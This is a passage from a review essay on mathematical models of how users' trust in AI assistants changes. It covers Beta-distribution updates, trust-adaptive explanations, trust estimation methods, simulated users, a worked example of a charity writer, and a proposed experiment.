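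This could mean that people give too little weight to each result, but they may also have started with firmer beliefs than the calculation assumed. These explanations are indistinguishable in the Beta model. For example, if $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and a success has half weight (0.5), one success raises trust from 0.67 to $4.5/6.5$, or 0.69. If a success has the full weight of 1 but the starting counts are 8 and 4, trust rises from 0.67 to $9/13$, which is the same number.

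People who ignore half of the results and respond fully to the rest will also move about half a step on average, even though no single response is a half-step. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore separates whether a reported belief moves at all from how far it moves when it does. A Beta model doesn't make this distinction, because every result shifts trust by some amount.

### Adapting to trust that users report

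Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether an assistant could make use of an accurate estimate of a user's trust. The participants were university graduates who answered school science questions and doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was correct. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help with the task. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant that was 71% accurate, or 64% accurate in a version that overstated its confidence.

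People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to switch to its answer when it disagreed with them. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Across the settings, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

Those correlations exaggerate how well trust predicts individual decisions, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the cases by trust level and correlated the averages. Suppose people with no trust switch 30% of the time and people with complete trust 70%, with a steady rise in between. The averages would correlate perfectly with trust, but knowing someone's trust would still leave each decision quite uncertain.

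The researchers then had the assistant respond to the ratings. When trust was below 5, it added an explanation supporting its answer, which reduced under-reliance. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why it might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did little to help people whose trust was low.

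One experiment used a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group. The assistant generated ten lines of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer, using the share of the ten that reached it as the confidence. In the adaptive group, it could also show one of these lines of reasoning for or against its answer. When trust was low, people in this group rejected 44% of correct advice, compared with 65% in the group without adaptation. When trust was high, they adopted 42% of wrong advice, compared with 56%.

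The benefit seems to carry over from a simulated assistant to a real one, at least for closed questions. But high trust is a problem only when it is unwarranted. Srinivasan and Thomason note that high trust may be less undesirable when the AI is much more accurate than the user, as today's strongest models would be on school science. Giving users reasons to doubt a correct answer could then do more harm than good. A fixed threshold of 8 doesn't account for this because it depends only on how much users trust the assistant, not on whether that trust matches its accuracy.

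### Estimating trust without asking

All of these interventions relied on trust ratings that people had just given, but few chatbot users would put up with a rating scale after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate the ratings from the interactions alone. They used 45 sessions to set up five methods and tested them on 30 others, which contained 900 interactions.

The simplest method was the assistant's accuracy over its last five answers. Another was the gap between the assistant's accuracy and the user's own accuracy so far. A third smoothed the whole record with the rule

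$$\tau_t = r\,(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

where $a_t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $r$ sets how fast old answers fade, and everyone starts at $\tau_0 = 0$. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is the Beta model with equal weights and a forgetting factor of $1-r$, once its total count has settled. The fourth method also weighted each answer by the assistant's confidence, and the fifth was a linear regression that predicted the change in trust after each problem.

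The table gives each method's correlation with reported trust and its F1 score for detecting moments of high and low trust. F1 combines the share of flagged moments that are correct with the share of real moments that the method flags. A method scores 0.5 if half the moments it flags are correct and it flags half the real ones.

| Method | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
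|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the last five answers | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Assistant's accuracy minus the user's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed record | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Smoothed record weighted by confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression on the change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Even the best-correlated estimate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in reported trust. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that surface features of an interaction are not enough to estimate trust, and that a model must consider other human factors.

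One such factor is probably a person's initial level of trust. The smoothed record gives the same estimate for two people who see the same sequence of right and wrong answers, even if one reports a trust of 3 throughout and the other an 8. Guo and Yang's model predicted ratings well with much the same kind of update, but it was given every tenth rating from the person whose trust it was predicting. The low correlations therefore don't show that the update rule is wrong. The methods might track changes in each person's trust quite well but miss the differences between people, and a correlation pooled across people can't separate the two.

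Errors in estimating trust could do harm, because badly timed help can make people perform worse. Showing supporting explanations on every problem lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the assistant overstated its confidence, showing reasons for doubt on every problem made high-trust participants do worse than they did with no intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason did not use estimated trust to trigger the interventions, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would remain if they had.

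The problem is harder in ordinary chat because the first four methods require information about whether the assistant's recent answers were right. A chatbot seldom has this information, and if it did, it could correct the answer. Evidence about users is also limited. Conversation logs record what people typed next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

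### Trust that rises without a right answer

Much of what people ask of a chatbot has no single right answer. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, tracked trust during one such task. They asked 302 native English speakers to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with GPT-4.1 available in a panel beside the text. After each exchange with the model, participants had to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the task alone, before they could send another request or finish.

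Nobody told the writers during the task whether a suggestion was good. Their trust in the assistant still rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, while their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.115. Park and colleagues suggest that writers judge a revision by surface qualities such as fluency, so each fluent reply feels like a success.

The Beta model can match this rise if every reply counts as a success. Average trust was 6.0, or 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose by about 0.018 per turn on that scale. With $w_s = 1$, a user with starting counts of $\alpha = 6.7$ and $\beta = 1.3$ would gain about that much trust from one success. The match is weak evidence for the model, because the starting counts can be chosen freely and the researchers didn't ask whether participants saw each reply as a success. The essays received grades for a bonus payment, and comparing those grades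 with trust would help show whether trust followed quality or only fluency.

Most people's trust also changed little, which the average doesn't show. The researchers counted only shifts of at least two points as changes. By that measure, trust was stable for 76.5% of participants, rose for 15.6% and fell for 1%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with 6.0 for the stable group. Part of this difference arises because someone who starts at 6 can't rise by two points on a scale that ends at 7. Participants also rated language models in general at the start, but later rated the one in the panel.

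Turns are also an awkward unit of time because participants chose how many requests to make, from 1 to 25, and rated their trust once for each. A writer who stopped trusting the model and finished the essay alone would give only one more rating, at the end, so the later turns come from people who still found the model worth asking.

The link between trust and reliance was weak. Park and colleagues compared each final essay with the text the model had produced. People whose confidence in their own ability fell used more of the model's wording and ideas than people whose confidence held steady, but people whose trust in the model rose used no more than people whose trust was stable. A trust model that predicted copying from trust alone would have left out the belief that mattered here, writers' confidence in their own ability.

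*Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* also describes how trust can level off without visible results, but it reports a computer simulation, and its abstract mentions no fit to human data. In the simulation, good impressions, positive feelings and greater use reinforce one another and raise trust. Then the novelty wears off and the user grows more distant from the system, which holds trust back or lowers it. All of this can happen even if the system's performance stays the same.

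A rise in trust followed by a plateau can't confirm this account, because the Beta model produces the same curve when performance is constant and trust starts below the level where it settles. If performance and the user's ability to spot errors both stay constant, expected trust can fall after this rise in the simulation, but not in the Beta model. Researchers would need to follow people for months to see such a decline, and Park and colleagues observed a single session.

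### Simulated users with a written trust state

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) represents trust as a few lines of text rather than a number. A language model plays a user with a given background and, before each message, writes a report on that user's state of mind. The report covers the user's goals, beliefs, emotions, current trust in the assistant and what caused that trust. It also records whether the assistant's last answer raised or lowered the user's confidence, and why. For example, an entry might record that confidence fell because the assistant gave general advice on saving when the user had asked about a particular loan.

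This format can represent much that the Beta model leaves out, such as a partly useful answer or a doubt about the assistant's motives. However, it has no fixed rule for how much trust should change, so the language model that simulates the user sets the amount each time.

The purpose is to train assistants, not to predict trust. A second model reads the report and writes a well-informed reply, and other models learn from such replies without seeing the report. On one test of whether a model follows a user's stated preferences, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 24.5% to 65.4%. Human reviewers also approved 98% of 1,240 sampled conversations for coherence and consistency with the user's profile. Neither result shows whether real people's trust would have changed in the same way, and Wang and colleagues describe the entries as control variables rather than measurements of a real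 user's mind.

Trust equations can be tested cheaply on users simulated by a language model, but the results would mainly reflect what the model has learned about how people are supposed to react. Simulated users may also detect errors at a different rate than real users. A model playing a novice still has its own knowledge of tax law, so it may notice an error that a novice would miss. A model playing an accountant may share the assistant's mistake and miss an error that an accountant would notice.

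### Closed questions and revealed answers

Only some of these attempts rest on data from people, and those that do differ in which of the five premises they kept.

| Study | Right-or-wrong results | User sees each result | One task | Unchanging system | Measure that stands for trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | yes | yes | yes, except in one experiment | no, by design | bet |
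| Li and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | acceptance of advice |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | yes | yes | yes | yes | rating |
| Biswas and colleagues | yes | yes | no | yes | estimate of accuracy |
| Park and colleagues | no | no | yes | yes | rating |

The first three studies tested predictions on people whose data had not been used to build the models. In all three, participants saw whether every answer was right. Park and colleagues dropped that condition, but they described average changes in trust and did not try to predict anyone's next rating. So far, researchers have tested such predictions largely under the conditions of the old experiments.

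Removing the previous result from either equation in Li and colleagues' model hurt its predictions more than removing the details of the case. Chatbot users often don't have that result, and the researchers warn that the model may not work without immediate feedback. Srinivasan and Thomason also concede that most real settings don't provide such feedback.

In one respect, the betting game was even further from ordinary use than the drone experiments. Its questions were invented, so participants could not judge an answer by its content and could use only the displayed confidence and the revealed result. Chatbot users usually have a full answer to read but are not shown a result.

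Closed questions are useful in these experiments because researchers can't tell whether trust is misplaced without knowing the right answer, and revealing it gives every participant the same evidence. Some real work, such as programming with automatic tests, resembles these experiments, and a trust model fitted to closed questions might do well there.

But even under these favourable conditions, the models predicted only moderately well. In the betting game, using a person's record to predict whether they would accept an answer raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, trust estimates based on the interactions alone had a correlation of at most 0.51 with reported trust. The only kind of adaptation that worked relied on asking people directly about their trust.

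Researchers could test how much revealing the correct answers affects trust ratings by repeating Srinivasan and Thomason's 30 problems, hiding the answers from half the participants, and applying the same five methods to both groups. Jones and colleagues made this comparison for persuasion and found that a bad record stopped mattering when the answers were hidden. If trust behaves the same way, the smoothed record of right and wrong answers should lose most of its correlation with the ratings in the group that doesn't see the correct answers.

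## What a model of trust in a general-purpose assistant would need

If users see few results, a model that predicts their trust has to describe how they judge an answer and what they do next, as well as how their trust changes. The repairs to the Beta model combine into a model with four parts: a state (what the user believes), an observation rule (how the user judges an output), an update rule (how that judgement changes the beliefs) and an action rule (what the user then does).

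Engineers already take a similar approach to describing people who supervise robots. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), 11 students kept a cursor on a moving ball while watching a robot collect objects from grocery shelves. After each attempt, the paper's model keeps 92% of the old trust and adds an amount that depends on which of seven events occurred. Another equation uses trust, attention to the ball and the difficulty of the object to calculate the chance that the person lets the robot carry on.

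One of the events is a request for help, which is neither a success nor a failure. When trust is at 7 on the 11-point scale, the fitted equation predicts a rise of 0.22 after the robot collects a hard-to-reach object, a drop of 0.99 after it fails to collect one, and a drop of only 0.04 after it asks for help. A trust model could include an assistant's questions as events in the same way.

### The four parts

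The state contains a pair of counts, $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, for the assistant's ability at each kind of task $k$. A further pair, $\alpha_A$ and $\beta_A$, describes how well its aims match the user's, for example whether it tries to inform them or only to please them. Trust in the assistant for task $k$ is the chance that it has both the ability and the right aims:

$$t_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_k+\beta_k}\cdot\frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_A+\beta_A}$$

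A Gaussian process over tasks would handle transfer better, but counts make the arithmetic easier to follow.

Aims need separate counts from ability because people's beliefs about the two seem to transfer differently between tasks. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, asked 400 people online whether to let a simulated drone choose its destination or to give up points to choose for it. The main results come from the 200 people told that the drone was a robot. They first saw how it performed on search missions, then judged it for mapping, which needed the same skill in bad weather, and for fire-fighting, which involved the same choice between safe and risky options. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings of the drone's skill differed from those for searching by 0.14 for mapping and 0.17 for fire-fighting. Their ratings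 of its willingness to take risks differed by 0.22 for mapping and 0.16 for fire-fighting.

A model that predicted delegation from overall trust alone also fitted worse than one that included skill and appetite for risk, even after a penalty for the latter's extra parameters. Part of this gap is unrelated to trust, because the trust-only model also left out the participants' own preferences, which strongly affected delegation. People who believed the drone took risks were more willing to delegate if they preferred the risky option themselves, and less willing if they didn't. The aims counts should therefore record whether the assistant's aims match this user's.

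The observation rule replaces the true result with the user's judgement. The share of correct outputs that the user accepts, $h_k$, and the detection rate, $d_k$, now vary by task. The rule also needs a weight $v$ for the quality of the evidence. If something outside the chat shows whether the output is correct, $v = 1$. If the user has only an impression, $v = u$, a number between 0 and 1.

In the update rule, a result on task $k$ that the user scores at $p$ changes the ability counts for every task $j$:

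$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \rho_{jk}\,v\,w_s\,p, \qquad \beta_j \leftarrow \beta_j + \rho_{jk}\,v\,w_f\,(1-b)(1-p)$$

Here $\rho_{jk}$ is the share of the evidence that transfers from task $k$ to task $j$ (1 when $j = k$), and $b$ is the share of a failure that the user blames on the assistant's aims. The aims counts change by $v\,w_s\,p$ and $v\,w_f\,b\,(1-p)$. If the user later learns that an impression was wrong, they subtract what it added to the counts and enter the confirmed result with $v = 1$. When they learn that the assistant has a new version, they shrink all the ability counts by a forgetting factor $\lambda$.

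The action rule compares expected losses, where $L$ is again the loss from acting on a wrong output and $c$ is the loss from making a check.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the output | $(1-t_k)\,L$ |
| Check it first | $c$ |
| Delegate, so that it takes effect unseen | $(1-t_k)\,L_D - g$ |

Delegating saves the time $g$ that the user would have spent reading the output, but the possible loss $L_D$ is usually larger than $L$. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user must judge both whether the output is correct and whether the agent should have acted at all. $L_D$ must therefore include the loss from a perfectly written email that the user did not want sent. People don't always pick the option with the lowest expected total loss, including time, so a final parameter $\kappa$ sets how consistently they do. A user who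 could do the work alone needs a fourth option, whose expected total loss depends on their confidence in their own ability.

### One user and three results

Nora writes reports for a charity and uses an assistant for sums and for finding references. She starts with counts of 4 and 2 for the assistant's ability at each task, and counts of 9 and 1 for its aims, so her trust is $0.67 \times 0.90$, or 0.60, for each task. Her other values are $w_s = 1$, $w_f = 2$, $\rho = 0.3$ between the two tasks, $u = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$.

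On Monday the assistant adds up a budget. She would lose 30 minutes if the total were wrong, and checking it takes two. With a 0.4 probability of error, accepting the total unchecked would lose her an expected $0.4 \times 30 = 12$ minutes, so she checks it and finds that it is right.

On Tuesday the assistant finds references for a report, and one of them doesn't exist. Looking them all up would take her 20 minutes, and she expects to lose 45 minutes if one is false. With her trust at 0.62, the expected loss from accepting them is 17 minutes, so she doesn't check. The references look fine to her, and she counts them as half a success. If they had been for a grant application, where she would expect to lose 300 minutes, the expected loss would have been 114 minutes and she would have looked them up.

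The following week a colleague can't find one of the papers. Nora removes the half success and enters a full failure.

| | Trust for sums | Trust for references | Belief in its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Correct sum, confirmed | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| False reference, unnoticed | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| The same failure, discovered | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The false reference raises her trust for a week. When she learns it is false, her trust in the assistant's sums falls below where it started, although every sum has been right. Accepting the next list of references without checking them would lose her 23 minutes on average, so she now looks them up.

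Suppose the company had announced a new version in between, which halved Nora's ability counts. If she blames the old version for the mistake, she halves the mistake's weight too, and her trust for references is still 0.48. If she blames the new version, she counts the mistake in full, and her trust falls to 0.40. The update rule therefore also requires an input for which version the user blames.

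### Twenty-three numbers instead of four

With three kinds of task, the combined model needs 23 numbers to describe a person.

| Part | What researchers must estimate | How many |
|---|---|---|
| State | Starting counts for each task and for aims | 8 |
| Observation rule | $h_k$ and $d_k$ for each task, and $u$ | 7 |
| Update rule | $w_s$, $w_f$, $b$, $\lambda$, and $\rho$ for each pair of tasks | 7 |
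| Action rule | $\kappa$ | 1 |

With ten kinds of task, the total is 93. These totals leave out the stakes and the effort of checking, which experimenters can set but a company would have to guess.

One participant can't supply enough data to estimate 23 numbers. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each person saw 30 results. According to *The Belief Update Gate*, which reanalyses those data, 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after a result, which leaves about ten changes per person.

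A person's trust can change without a change in the rating they report. Nora's trust for references rises from 0.62 to 0.64 on Tuesday, and she might not bother to move a slider that far. Among reports that did change, the average change was about 95% of what Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with about half when the analysis includes unchanged reports. But the 95% probably overstates how much people update their beliefs, since small changes are the most likely to go unreported. A model fitted to ratings therefore also needs a rule for when a change in trust changes the rating.

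Researchers can estimate less for each person by measuring $h_k$ and $d_k$ directly, if they know the right answers, and by assuming that everyone shares the same transfer and forgetting. Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted 29 parameters this way, using 660 attempts pooled from 11 participants. However, the model then describes an average person, who may not resemble any of the participants.

More data of the same kind would still leave several numbers undetermined, because something else produces the same ratings or the same acceptance.

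| Number | What can imitate it | Data that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| $d_k$, errors noticed | An assistant with a different error rate | Independent marks for each answer, and the user's own verdict |
| $u$, credit for unconfirmed answers | A lighter failure weight | Results revealed for a random subset of answers |
| $b$, blame on aims | Strong transfer of ability between tasks | Failures that are clearly accidental or clearly self-serving |
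| $\lambda$, forgetting | A real change in how often the assistant fails | A change of version at a known time, announced only to some users |
| $\kappa$, consistency of choice | Trust that is further from the point where the choice changes | The same task at different stakes |

The Beta model has a milder version of this problem. Multiplying all four of its numbers by ten leaves every predicted level of trust unchanged, so the average ratings determine only the ratios between them. Guo and Yang get their overall size from the scatter of the ratings, since larger numbers give a narrower distribution. Careless use of the slider will therefore look like weakly held beliefs.

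Asking people directly about an assistant's aims may not show how much they blame error and how much they blame deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, average ratings of error and deception differed by at most 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, whatever the advisor's record.

Researchers can infer even less about trust from acceptance when a task is easy. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's fitted equation, with typical attention to the ball, raising trust from 3 to 7 increases the chance that a person relies on the robot from 79% to 89% for hard-to-reach objects. For easy-to-reach objects, the chance is about 99% at both trust levels.

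### An experiment that could separate them

A study could give 600 people the same assistant and have each of them make 60 requests over two weeks, divided equally between sums, references for a claim and questions about a contract. The researchers would need to know the right answer to every request. One third of the participants would see all the right answers, one third would see none, and the rest would see 30%, chosen at random by a computer because people who choose for themselves tend to look up whatever seems odd. Some right answers would arrive a day late, to test whether people withdraw trust they have already given.

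Comparing the three groups would show how much credit users give to unconfirmed answers. Suppose a user has a single pair of counts, 4 and 2, with the usual weights of 1 and 2, and the assistant gets 14 of 20 answers right. Suppose too that any answer whose correctness isn't revealed looks right to the user.

| Results revealed | Trust after 20 answers if unconfirmed answers count for nothing ($u = 0$) | Trust if they count in full ($u = 1$) |
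|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Halfway through, the researchers would replace the model for half of each group with one better at sums and worse at references. They would announce a new version to half the people who got one and half the people who didn't. If the announcement alone makes people forget, the next failure should lower trust more in people who heard it than in people who didn't, even if their model stayed the same. The researchers would have to tell participants about the false announcements afterwards.

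The stakes and the price of checking an answer would vary randomly between requests. After some requests, participants would rate their trust for one of the three tasks, often not the one they had just used. After others, before any result appeared, they would say whether they thought the answer was right. These judgments would give $h_k$ and $d_k$. Since that question may make people read more carefully, some participants should never get it.

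The closest existing study is by Biswas and colleagues, but their 240 participants saw every result, and the assistant's accuracy on each task never changed. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, but each participant saw either all the results or none.

The proposed study is limited to requests with known answers, which leave out much of what people want from an assistant, such as advice about a friend. It could estimate how people treat unconfirmed answers, but only for questions whose answers can be confirmed.

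### Trust as the chance that abilities meet demands

A different design needs far fewer numbers. Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe a machine by a few abilities and each task by how much of each ability it demands, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the machine has ability $a_i$ and the task demands $D_i$, the chance of success is

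$$\prod_i \left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma_i(D_i-a_i)}}\right]^{\zeta_i}$$

Each factor is close to 1 when the ability far exceeds the demand and close to 0 when the ability falls far short. $\gamma_i$ and $\zeta_i$ set how sharply the factor changes. The user doesn't know $a_i$ but believes it lies between a lower and an upper limit, and trust is the average chance of success over that range.

The limits move as the assistant succeeds or fails at tasks. Suppose a single ability has limits that start at 0 and 1, and the change from success to failure is very sharp. A success on a task that demands 0.4 raises the lower limit to 0.4, and a failure on one that demands 0.8 lowers the upper limit to 0.8. Trust is then 1 for any task that demands less than 0.4, 0.75 for one that demands 0.5, and 0.25 for one that demands 0.7. A success on a hard task therefore raises trust for all easier tasks, while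 a success on an easy task raises it only a little for harder ones. Soh and colleagues observed this asymmetry, but their basic Gaussian model could not reproduce it.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model with 284 people online. Participants rated how much sensing and how much computing each of four driving tasks would demand of an automated car. They then watched short videos of the car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated their trust in the car to do the fourth. The model's average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for the Gaussian process model and 0.280 for a linear model with a single level of trust. Some of this advantage may come from the new model's use of each participant's own ratings of the tasks, since the Gaussian process model used only word vectors computed from the task descriptions.

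With two abilities, the formula has four numbers to estimate, as many as the Beta model. But it also requires someone to rate the demands of every task, which Azevedo-Sa and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback. A chatbot user who had to rate the difficulty of each request would soon stop doing so.

The limits also reflect very little experience. If the machine succeeds a hundred times at a task that demands 0.4 and then fails once, both limits end up at 0.4, just as they would after one success and one failure. They therefore poorly describe an assistant that sometimes fails at random. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues suggest fitting the limits to the share of successes instead when a robot has to decide how far to trust a person. This method would solve the problem.

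The trust model assumes that a machine that can do a demanding task can also do a less demanding one. This is often false of language models, but their users tend to believe it, so the assumption may help predict users' trust even where it is a bad guide to which answers they should trust.

The approach handles doubt about an assistant's aims better than the combined model does. Honesty can be one of the abilities, and tasks can require different amounts of it. A user who suspects that an assistant favours its developer's products could then distrust its comparison of phones but not its arithmetic. In the combined model, doubt about the assistant's aims lowers trust in every task by the same proportion. The experiment covered only sensing and computing, so treating honesty as an ability is still untested.

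### The case for staying simple

Each extra number a model fits lets it match accidents in the data as well as real patterns, which makes its predictions for new people worse. This problem, called overfitting, is a risk with trust data because each person gives so few ratings. Soh and colleagues compared a neural network that could learn any update rule with a Gaussian process that had to follow Bayes' rule and started with two imagined past experiences. For new people judging the household robot, the average error was 0.173 for the network and 0.161 for the Gaussian process. For driving, the errors were about equal.

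*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) defends the Beta model as easy to explain, likely to generalize and more accurate than competing models. The model also needs little data from each new user. In Guo and Yang's test, with a trust rating every tenth trial after the training session, the typical error was 0.068 after 40 training trials and 0.076 after five.

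A trust model that includes no belief about the assistant's aims is enough for some purposes. For example, a company may want to forecast whether programmers will keep accepting a coding assistant's suggestions. The programmers use the assistant for one kind of work, automatic tests soon reveal many of its failures, and an occasional rating corrects the forecast. Adding a belief about the assistant's aims would probably make the forecast worse.

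The simple model is less useful to a company that wants to know where its users trust the assistant too much. Trust can be high because users have seen good work or because they have missed bad work, and a more accurate forecast of trust doesn't show which. For this purpose, the observation rule is worth its extra parameters even if it barely improves the predicted ratings.

Researchers could start with the Beta model and add one part at a time, keeping each part only if it improves predictions for people whose data they did not use to fit the model. The proposed experiment would favour the Beta model if a failure on references lowered trust for sums as much as for references, and if the Beta model predicted new people's ratings as well as the larger model. It would favour the larger model if trust fell mainly for references, and if people who saw fewer results trusted the same assistant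 more.

### The case for no update rule at all

Beacock and colleagues would object to both models, because they think users weigh what an assistant adds to their lives against the harm an error could do. In the terms used here, they would keep only the action rule. Each person would have a fixed level of trust for each kind of task, and would choose based on the stakes and how much they felt they gained.

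When users get no feedback, a constant may predict their behaviour as well as a more elaborate model. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant's success at changing users' minds did not systematically rise or fall from one conversation to the next, regardless of its record.

A model with a fixed level of trust fails once people see results. In the first experiment, which gave feedback, participants whose assistant was always right adopted its answer in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. When the assistant was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Fixed trust cannot produce both trends, so the perceived gains would have to change with the assistant's record, which amounts to an update rule.

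People can lose trust in an assistant and still keep using it, so a test of this view has to use stakes at which a small fall in trust would change what they do. For Nora's references, accepting and checking are equally good choices when her trust is $1 - 20/45$, or 0.56, so a drop from 0.62 to 0.48 moves her from accepting to checking. Beacock and colleagues would have a strong case if people like her went on accepting answers at such stakes after seeing a failure, and if their ratings of what the assistant did for them predicted their choices better than its record did.
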